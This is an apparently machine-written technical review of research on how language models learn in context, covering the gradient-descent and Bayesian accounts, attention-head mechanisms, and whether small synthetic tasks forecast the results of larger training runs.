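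Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer instead of setting its weights by hand. Each sequence had ten noiseless examples of a new linear function of ten variables. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those from one gradient step with the best learning rate. After they corrected for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-set ones left the loss unchanged. Both layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

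This network is far from the Bayesian predictor. Ten noiseless examples determine ten weights, so the Bayesian predictor makes no error, whereas the best single gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are therefore competing descriptions of a one-layer network.

The gradient-descent account fitted deeper networks less well. Five-layer networks beat five steps of plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, once von Oswald and colleagues had tuned two numbers for each layer. The agreement was worse in networks with ordinary softmax attention and normalization. The researchers expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", but they hypothesized that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms.

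### The objections from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two claims in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on text make the two equivalent on every well-defined task. The regression experiments support only the first claim, and Shen and colleagues make three arguments against the second.

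Their first argument is that the regression networks and language models were trained on different kinds of data. The regression networks trained on the same kind of problem they later solved in context, always laid out as input–output pairs followed by a query. Language models train on text that was not written to teach this format. This difference removes the main reason to expect language models to work the same way, though it doesn't show that they work differently.

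The second argument is that the hand-set weights are implausibly sparse. Applied to LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, the construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in some attention matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. I doubt this argument is strong, because only certain products of the matrices matter, and rotating the coordinates in which the network stores its vectors makes sparse matrices dense without changing any prediction. Testing what the matrices compute would be more informative than counting their zeros.

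The third argument is that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Across ten orderings of eight examples from a news classification task, LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more than those of copies trained by gradient descent or by either of two variants that process examples in sequence. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but a network could still approximate gradient descent and be sensitive to order.

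Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight labeled examples in a prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, for four text classification tasks. Fine-tuning generally did worse. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model correctly classified 42% of news articles and 49% of film-review sentences, and it took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. The ten most probable tokens after in-context learning also overlapped less with the top ten after fine-tuning than with the top ten when the prompt gave the same examples in a different order.

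The overlap result is weaker than it looks, because pairs of models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates and training times mostly had little overlap with each other too. The accuracy result is harder to dismiss, but it concerns gradient descent on LLaMA's own parameters, whereas the steps in the regression construction update a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning a single matrix in one middle or one deep layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models.

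The claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the whole model comes from Damai Dai and colleagues, who reported similarities between the two in real language models in 2023. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison and added untrained models as a control. For each layer, they compared the direction in which in-context examples changed the activations with the direction in which fine-tuning changed them, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The table shows their scores averaged over five data sets.

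| Model | Changes to attention outputs | Changes to attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained except for embeddings and normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |

An untrained model can't learn in context, so its score of 0.09 must come from something else. The trained model scores only modestly higher on the second measure. Deutch and colleagues also found that one of the original measures is flawed because it rescales each vector before taking differences. Two random changes can score 0.25 on it if they are large enough.

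Deutch and colleagues also raise a structural objection. Fine-tuning computes the loss at the end of the network, so a layer's update depends on the layers after it. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers computed. They therefore tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using its own provisional prediction. Average similarity over six data sets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, but both values are still low. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the regression networks, because their steps update a shallow model.

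Some newer evidence again supports gradient descent, but in a much weaker sense. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* concludes that language models predict hidden Markov sequences with "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The paper proves that a transformer can fit weights on recent symbols by gradient descent within its forward pass, and its experiments suggest that language models use something like those weights. But ridge regression would produce similar weights, so the experiments are better evidence that the models use such weights than that they fit them by gradient descent.

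The dispute was therefore largely about what "gradient descent" refers to. The original result still holds for small networks trained on regression. The mistakes were assuming that the training data and objective would not matter, and extending a claim about a small implicit model to the language model's own parameters. Nobody has ruled out that pretrained models sometimes run gradient descent on some implicit model.

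### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head attends to the token after the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads might be the main source of in-context learning in transformers of every size.

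"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives strong causal evidence for small networks with only attention layers, where removing induction heads impaired in-context learning. For larger models with feed-forward layers, its evidence is correlational. Induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as in-context learning improved. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context.

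A second candidate, a set of attention heads called function-vector heads, appeared soon afterwards. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that language models compress the task shown in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a single vector. Adding this function vector, which the heads supply, to a model's activations makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

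*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The comparison required a score for each type.

- For induction, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and measured how much attention a head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time.
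- For function vectors, they shuffled the labels in a prompt so that the examples were useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The two sets of heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, the scores are correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked in about the same range by function-vector score.

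Because of this correlation, removing induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. When they removed heads by score alone, both types mattered, but function-vector heads mattered more. They then repeated the removals while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal.

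The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head had similar effects, so an experiment on that model alone would have given no reason to prefer one explanation. This result is hard to interpret, though. The model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and sparing one head is a much weaker control than sparing about 20 of the 1,024 heads in a larger model. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to form. The similar effects may therefore reflect weak function-vector heads more than strong induction heads.

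They still attribute most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the measure rather than to model size. When they used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although this gap narrowed as models grew. A model can lower its loss late in a text just by repeating names and phrases, which induction heads are good at, whereas working out a task from ten labeled examples is a different ability.

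The original finding carried over reasonably well on its own measure, but that measure lacked construct validity because it did not stand for few-shot learning as assumed. If Olsson and colleagues had scored few-shot accuracy from the start, they might still have drawn the wrong conclusions from the small models, but the later dispute would have been only about model size.

Induction heads may also help other heads form during training, which removing them from a finished model can't reveal. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only after about 16,000 steps. Many of them had started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector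 mechanism. Suppressing induction heads throughout training would test this, because if the conjecture is right, function-vector heads should then form later or not at all.

### The martingale test

Testing whether a language model is Bayesian is hard because nobody knows its prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem by using a property that Bayesian predictors have under any prior, as long as they treat the data as exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when the order of the observations carries no information, as with tosses of a single coin.

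The property is that a predictor can't learn anything from data it made up. Suppose a predictor that follows Laplace's rule has seen one head, so its forecast of heads is 2/3. It now generates the next toss from its own forecast. With probability 2/3 it generates a head and its forecast rises to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it generates a tail and its forecast falls to 1/2. The average is

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac34+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23,$$

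which is where it started. A predictor whose forecast rose to 0.9 after the second head would have an average of 0.77, and so would have become more confident of heads with no new evidence. A sequence of forecasts that stays the same on average is called a martingale, and the general condition is that

$$p(z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1.$$

Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin tosses to several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, results outside that range became more frequent. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They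 concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

They acknowledge that long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance at each step of going off track, for example by starting to write something other than coin tosses, will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step ones. They therefore relied mainly on short sequences and removed outliers. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

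The assumption of exchangeability is a more serious limit. A Bayesian predictor that allows for hidden changes should fail the test. In the earlier two-state hidden Markov model, after a single 1, the optimal forecast of another 1 is 0.641 for the next step but 0.55 for a step in the distant future, because the state will probably have changed by then. A language model reads a list of tosses as text, where order usually matters. A violation therefore shows that the model is not Bayesian about a single fixed coin, but it may still be Bayesian under other assumptions.

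### Coin tosses in a prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) later compared the forecasts themselves with a reference, using open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Before seeing any tosses, every model favored heads. Models without post-training typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models actual tosses improved their forecasts more than stating the bias did. Three tosses helped considerably, but even a hundred did not make the forecasts fully match the coin's actual bias.

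To see how the models weighed old evidence, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses. They compared the forecasts with a version of the Bayesian update that gradually forgets. It keeps a count for heads, $\alpha$, and one for tails, $\beta$, and multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

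With $\gamma=1$, this is the ordinary update for a fixed coin. With a smaller $\gamma$, the counts add up to at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, which is a rough measure of how many past tosses influence the model.

| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Tosses remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, post-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 |
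| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a slight discount and attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors, but the fitted values suggest otherwise. With $\gamma=0.31$, the latest toss carries 69% of the weight, so the forecast after a head is at least 0.69 regardless of the earlier tosses. For a fixed coin, that is a serious error in updating. It might be more reasonable if a model expects the coin to change, as it did in these sequences, but nobody has measured what changes the models expect. The table only partly supports their statement that post-trained models generally forget faster, since Mistral's post-trained model forgot more slowly.

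Forgetting also exposes a gap in the martingale test. If the forgetful predictor generates its next toss from its own forecast $p$, its expected forecast afterwards is

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha+p}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1}=p,$$

because $\alpha=p(\alpha+\beta)$. It passes the test for every value of $\gamma$, even though it may remember hardly more than one toss. Falck and colleagues had a separate check that could catch this, which measures whether a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks as fast as it should when the number of tosses grows. On that check, GPT-3 and Mistral came close to the Bayesian rate, while the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly.

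The effect of size is unclear. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from size in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often somewhat worse. *BayesBench* (2026) reports a different pattern over 100 tosses of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Larger models separated the three coins more clearly but often pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1, while smaller models often stayed too close to the middle. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.745 for heads on the next toss, so a forecast near 1 is badly wrong.

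Small transformers trained on coins come within a small fraction of a bit of the optimum, but the language models don't. They update in the same direction as the small transformers, but not by the same amount. The most obvious reason is a difference in priors, since the small transformers were trained on the coins they later forecast, whereas a language model has to infer from the prompt what kind of sequence it is reading.

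### Hidden Markov sequences in a prompt

Language models do better with long sequences from hidden Markov models. Dai and colleagues found that the language models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum, and that they were competitive with expert-designed models in predicting the decisions of real animals. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* extends the work to 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 75 settings, each with four hidden states, which differed in how often the state changed, how noisy the symbols were and how many symbols there were. As the context grew to 4,096 symbols, the models' forecasts in most settings moved towards those of the forward algorithm run with the true probabilities.

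This convergence is weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than it sounds, because the comparison measures something like regret, not the gap to Bayes, and many non-Bayesian methods also have low regret after thousands of symbols. The paper therefore compared the forecasts with those of several other algorithms, but none of them matched in every setting. In the most informative setting, the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good predictor had to combine evidence over a long stretch. By position 64, the language model's forecasts had instead converged to those of a linear predictor that uses only the last few symbols.

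The paper then examined the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model. A linear probe recovered the belief over three hidden states, and the recovered beliefs formed a noisy version of the kind of fractal Shai and colleagues had found in their small transformer. Replacing the activations with those from another sequence moved the forecast towards the belief for that sequence, even when the edit changed only the few directions the probe used. In the slow, noisy setting, however, editing the belief in the first layers had no effect, even though it was easy to decode there.

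The paper also compared possible intermediate quantities. In the slow setting, inserting forecasts based only on the current symbol had almost no effect, but inserting the short-window predictor's forecasts changed the output strongly. When symbols nearly identified the state, both worked. The paper concludes that language models do not carry out optimal step-by-step inference. The interventions alone can't establish this, because inserting the exact belief also steered the model, and that belief is closely related to the short-window forecasts. The model's own forecasts in the slow setting are better evidence.

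This is one of the few cases where a mechanism in a small network resembles one in larger models. The one-layer transformer in the same paper, trained on a single hidden Markov model, also relied on a short window. The resemblance doesn't extend to OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly even though a probe could recover the exact belief from its activations. Even replacing the model's whole activation vector did not move its forecast to the one the belief implied.

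### Geometric signatures in larger models

Researchers can also look in language models for the internal structure that small networks had, without using a solvable input. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for three signatures from their wind tunnels: keys that are nearly at right angles, value vectors that lie along a curve ordered by uncertainty, and attention that narrows from layer to layer. They examined models of up to 14 billion parameters and two larger models that use only part of their parameters for each token. They report that the first two signatures persist in every architecture they tested.

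The claim about keys fails when compared with the paper's own baseline. For each attention head, the paper measures the average absolute cosine between columns of the matrix that produces the keys, where 0 means exact right angles. Trained models scored between 0.034 and 0.18. The paper gives the average for random vectors as 0.02 to 0.04, and its formula $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ gives even lower values for the widths $d$ of these models.

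| Model | Width | Trained keys | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 0.034–0.051 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.018 |

The trained keys are two to ten times further from right angles than random ones. The paper instead reports a two- to tenfold improvement because it compares them with untrained Pythia models, for which it gives a value of 0.35 to 0.45. That figure is puzzling, since such models normally start from independent random weights and should score about 0.025. Elsewhere the paper gives the random value as 0.11, by using the number of columns in place of their length, and also as 0.40 to 0.45. Llama's keys would be no closer to right angles than random ones even if the random value were 0.11. The keys in the wind tunnels were also close to random, so there may have been no signature to carry over.

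The results for the value vectors are mixed. When prompts covered only mathematics instead of several subjects, the first two principal directions accounted for 74% of the variation in Llama-3.2-1B, up from 51%. The share barely changed in Phi-2 and was nearly 100% either way in Pythia-410M. But in all three models, position along the main direction correlated less strongly with the uncertainty of the forecast when prompts covered only mathematics. In Pythia-410M, the absolute correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.14.

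Agarwal and colleagues also tested updating with prompts that label up to eight words as positive or negative, comparing the models' uncertainty with an exact Bayesian calculation. The average error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These errors are large for the task. If the exact value is the uncertainty about whether a word is positive, it stays between about 0.5 and 1 bit for up to eight labels, so a forecaster that always reported 0.75 bits would never be off by more than about 0.25. The models' activations provide stronger evidence of updating. In Qwen2.5-7B, they moved steadily along the main direction as labels accumulated, and in the other models tested, this movement largely disappeared when the labels were shuffled.

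DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, showed no such movement. Its value vectors still became more concentrated when prompts covered only mathematics, so a model can have this signature without using it to update. Finding it in another model is therefore poor evidence that the model infers anything.

In the most direct test, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with uncertainty from the value vectors in five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the match with the Bayesian calculation changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction instead slightly improved the match. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it. Even that may overstate its role, because a correlation of 0.27 means that the direction accounted for only about 7%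 of the variation in uncertainty. The model could easily represent the rest in directions they didn't remove.

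## Small synthetic tasks that predicted larger training runs

Small synthetic tasks have worked better for forecasting outcomes, such as which of two architectures will predict text better, than for explaining how language models learn in context.

### Recall and compression scores

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, built 21 tiny networks from different combinations of attention, convolutions, recurrent layers and feed-forward layers. They tested each network on six tasks, three of which were versions of key–value recall. The other three required the network to copy selected tokens in order, compress a sequence into one vector from which a small network could rebuild it, and memorize a fixed set of pairs during training. A network's score was its average accuracy over the tasks at several levels of difficulty. Because tuning matters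 so much for small networks, they tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay each time and kept the best.

They then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on text. For each architecture and amount of compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token. Networks that alternate attention with another kind of layer had done best on the small tasks, by 8.1% in average accuracy, and they also did best on text. Their perplexity was up to 20% lower than that of established architectures for the same compute, a difference of 0.32 bits per token.

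The correlation is clearest among versions of a single architecture. Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions, and Poli and colleagues improved it in four ways, for example by interleaving attention layers. As the average score on the small tasks rose, the best perplexity fell roughly linearly at every compute budget. They repeated the comparison with Mamba and a hybrid version of it, and the one with the higher score again had the lower perplexity. This adds little evidence, because chance alone would rank two designs correctly half the time.

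Across classes of architecture, Poli and colleagues found a noisier correlation. Scores on the memorization task were not associated with perplexity, perhaps because the architectures hardly differed on it. The ranking on text also changed when they trained on single bytes instead of tokens, with the Transformer behind the alternatives at every budget. The same small-task scores cannot match both rankings, so they can at best predict the ranking for one way of presenting text.

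Later researchers have sometimes relied on these tasks more heavily than the evidence allows. *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) calls them a "reliable predictor of large-scale behavior" and cites their validation on more than 500 language models. But most of those models were trained to find the best model size for each architecture and compute budget. The correlation is across architectures, of which there were far fewer.

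Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) provide a counterexample in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*. They scored single-layer recurrent networks on three of the tasks (recall, selective copying and compression), then trained language models of about 210 million parameters with the same architectures. The table shows four of these architectures. DeltaNet is a recurrent network that corrects what it has stored when it writes something new. The second-to-last column gives accuracy at finding a planted fact in a text, where chance is 25%.

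| Architecture | Average score on small tasks | Small recall task | Planted fact in text | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.916 | 100% | 23% | 31.6 |
| DeltaNet | 0.889 | 100% | 99% | 16.6 |
| Mamba2 | 0.844 | 100% | 28.5% | 18.7 |
| Simple linear recurrence | 0.780 | 78% | 28% | 20.7 |

The LSTM was near the top on the small tasks but was by far the worst language model, 0.93 bits per token behind DeltaNet. Across the eleven architectures with both figures, the rank correlation between small-task score and quality on text is about −0.1, or 0.1 without the LSTM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Dubinin and colleagues explain that perplexity on web text mostly rewards local patterns and retrieval, and much less the ability to track a changing state. The small recall task should have been able to predict retrieval, but it was so easy that three of these architectures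 had perfect scores, and it couldn't distinguish between them. On the harder recall task of Agarwal and colleagues, the LSTM was at chance. These scores would have been a poor guide for choosing a language model, although the comparison leaves out half of Poli and colleagues' tasks and mixes classes of architecture, where they had warned of noise.

### The synthetic playground

*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used harder tasks and somewhat larger networks, with up to about 100 million parameters. Allen-Zhu calls the set of tasks a synthetic playground. In every task, the network has to answer without writing down intermediate steps.

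| Task | What the network does | How Allen-Zhu scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follows a chain of up to 16 links listed in the input | Accuracy |
| Brevo | Lists everything that one item in a graph depends on | Whether the list is complete and in a valid order |
| Capo | Recalls invented biographies after 100 exposures | Bits of knowledge per parameter |
| Mano | Evaluates arithmetic expressions modulo 23 | Accuracy |
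| Lano | Generates sentences of an artificial grammar | Share of valid sentences, and KL divergence from the true probabilities |

The main discovery was a small addition to the network. A transformer moves information between positions only through attention, even when a token needs something from the token just before it. Allen-Zhu added "Canon layers", which provide a direct local route. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, a Canon layer replaces it with

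$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}.$$

The four vectors $w_i$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored near 0% on chains of four links, while the same network with Canon layers scored above 50% on chains of eight. All networks had the same limited training, so Allen-Zhu interprets such results as differences in how fast architectures learn a skill. The results don't show what the architectures could learn with more training.

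The playground experiments also ranked three recurrent architectures: gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. GLA is the simplest, since it only decays its memory and adds each new entry. With Canon layers, it performed about as well as the other two. All three did much worse than transformers on Depo, although their memories were more than large enough to hold the whole input.

Allen-Zhu first checked these findings on 1.3-billion-parameter language models trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies. Most of the differences disappeared. Changing only the random seed moved some benchmark scores by up to 4 points and others by up to 9, and the benefit of Canon layers for a standard transformer was too small to distinguish from this variation. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the forecast was wrong.

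### The test at 1 to 8 billion parameters

Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports 64 much longer runs, which trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each model at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating runs with new seeds.

| Forecast from the playground | Result in the large runs |
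|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Held in all eight matched pairs of runs |
| With Canon layers, weaker position encoding helps on inputs longer than those in training | Held for the two changes together |
| Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Held for training loss, mostly for benchmarks |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Mostly held |
| Recurrent models are poor at retrieval despite large memories | Held |
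| Recurrent models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than transformers | Unchecked, because nearly all models stayed near chance |

The first forecast has the best support. At every size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers scored higher than the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. The gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points on that average and 1.3 to 2.9 points on MMLU, a widely used exam of knowledge and problem solving. If Canon layers made no difference and the eight pairs were independent, the chance of a gain in all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs share data and seeds, so they are not fully independent, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck. It is less certain that Canon layers caused the whole gain, because the large models that had them also used a weaker form of position encoding, and no large run separates the two changes.

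The most quoted figure is the saving in training tokens. Allen-Zhu found the number of tokens $t_C$ at which the model with Canon layers first reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score, and computed the saving as $1-t_C/T$, where $T$ is the ordinary model's total. With 1 trillion training tokens, this gives 27.7% at 8 billion parameters (which Allen-Zhu rounds to about 30%), 32.0% at 3 billion and 25.5% at 1.3 billion. MMLU scores fluctuate by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so the first crossing depends partly on chance. At 8 billion parameters, smoothing the curve gives 25.5% to 28.1%, and moving the target by a point either way gives 26.5% to 33.9%. At 1.3 billion, moving the target gives 20.6% to 46.0%. The playground experiments predicted a benefit, but nobody had predicted how large it would be.

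The results for recurrent models fit the predictions less closely. As forecast, Canon layers lowered the training loss most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every size and learning rate. But on the benchmark average at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, as much as GLA and more than Gated DeltaNet, which gained 0.5. With Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet were within 0.3 points of each other at every size and had nearly the same training loss, though Gated DeltaNet was a point ahead on MMLU at 8 billion.

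It is also unclear whether the Gated DeltaNet comparison was a forecast. Allen-Zhu added those experiments to Part 4.1 after a conference had accepted the paper, and the current version already cites the large runs. The results for transformers, GLA and Mamba2 were in the earlier version, so they are better evidence that a small experiment can predict a large one.

### Retrieval and two-hop questions

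To test retrieval, Allen-Zhu wrote five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", scattered them through unrelated Wikipedia text and asked models for the first person's birth year. With no Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the recurrent models fell to between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, both 8-billion-parameter transformers scored above 97%, and the best recurrent model of that size scored 68%.

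The recurrent models had more than enough memory for five names and years, since each block of an 8-billion-parameter model carries about a million numbers from one token to the next. Allen-Zhu suggests that they have trouble learning what to keep because the question comes only at the end. This agrees with the playground's account of the same weakness, although accuracy alone can't show whether a model failed to store a year or failed to read it back. Their accuracy did improve with size, from as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to at least 94.9% at 8 billion with 500 tokens of text, so the deficit may shrink further in larger models.

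Standard benchmarks did not reveal the retrieval problem, since GLA and Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers had higher average scores than either type of transformer. A popular test that hides one artificial sentence in a long text did not reveal it at 500 tokens either. Every model scored above 99%, probably because the hidden sentence stands out. The small tasks were a better indicator of retrieval problems than the usual large-scale measurements.

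The two-hop test gives the birth years of three people and pairs each with a new person born in the same year. The model must complete the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Even with no other text in the input, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 percentage points of that. Those transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of their advantage. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers were also unreliable.

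### Is the playground the better instrument?

Allen-Zhu had planned to judge the playground by the large runs, but came closer to judging the large runs by the playground. If nearly every model is guessing, a large run cannot show which architecture is better at two-hop reasoning. A run big enough to learn it would probably still fail at three hops, and nobody can afford one for every design. The same architectures show clear differences in the playground, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

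This shows that the playground is more sensitive than the large runs, but not that its rankings also hold for models trained on text. The large runs are not sensitive enough to test those rankings for two-hop reasoning, so the playground's forecast about that skill remains unchecked.

There is still some reason to trust it. Canon layers showed no visible benefit after 100 billion tokens and a clear one after a trillion, so in at least one disagreement between the small and large experiments, the large one was misleading. (Allen-Zhu changed both the text and its quantity, and either could have made the difference.) The retrieval forecast also held, and following two links requires retrieval. In addition, the only models that scored above chance on two-hop questions were transformers, as the playground results would predict. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error at 50% is about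 1.6 points, so their lead over guessing is not due to the particular questions sampled.

The main problem is that models in the playground train on each skill directly, with plenty of examples at every level of difficulty, while web text contains few such examples, scattered among other material. The architecture that learns fastest in the playground might therefore not be the one that learns most from web text. The successful forecasts about benchmarks and one-step retrieval do not test whether this happens with multi-step reasoning.

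Researchers could also use Allen-Zhu's argument to dismiss any null result that counts against the playground, by attributing the missing difference to an insensitive large run. To avoid this, they would need to show that the large run can detect some other difference of similar size in the same skill. If it can, but doesn't detect the predicted difference, the forecast has failed. Until researchers have done that check, the playground is a good way to decide which designs to put through an expensive test, but it cannot replace that test.

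### A law for learning from examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, studied the curve that relates the number of examples in a prompt to the probability that a model gives to the next one. They derived its shape by assuming that the model is a Bayesian predictor choosing between tasks. In the two-task form, let $\rho_+$ be the prior probability of the task in the examples, and $P_+$ the probability which that task gives to each example. Let $\rho_-$ and $P_-$ be the same quantities for the alternative. After $n$ examples, the next one has probability

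$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}}.$$

With $K=1$, the law is the posterior predictive for a run of equally informative examples. Arora and colleagues let $K$ vary because an example can contain many tokens and a model may learn more or less from each. This added flexibility means that a good fit does not establish correct Bayesian updating.

The law has an interesting consequence for post-training. The two tasks are equally probable when

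$$n=\frac{\ln(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K\ln(P_+/P_-)},$$

so dividing the prior odds of a behavior by a factor $f$ only delays it by $\ln f/(K\ln(P_+/P_-))$ examples. Take $P_+=0.8$, $P_-=0.2$ and $K=1$. If the behavior starts with a prior of 1%, the two tasks are level after 3.3 examples. If post-training makes its prior odds a hundred times lower, they are level after 6.6. After five examples the next one has probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.26 in the second, but after ten it has a probability of about 0.8 in both. Under this law, lowering the prior without changing what the model knows about the behavior cannot remove it for good.

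Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on networks with up to 114 million parameters, trained on sequences from five hidden Markov models with equal prior probabilities. The Bayesian law and three non-Bayesian formulas fit whole curves about equally well. When each was fitted to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and more for the others. Because the researchers knew the sources, they could also check the fitted priors, which were noisy but roughly equal, like the true ones.

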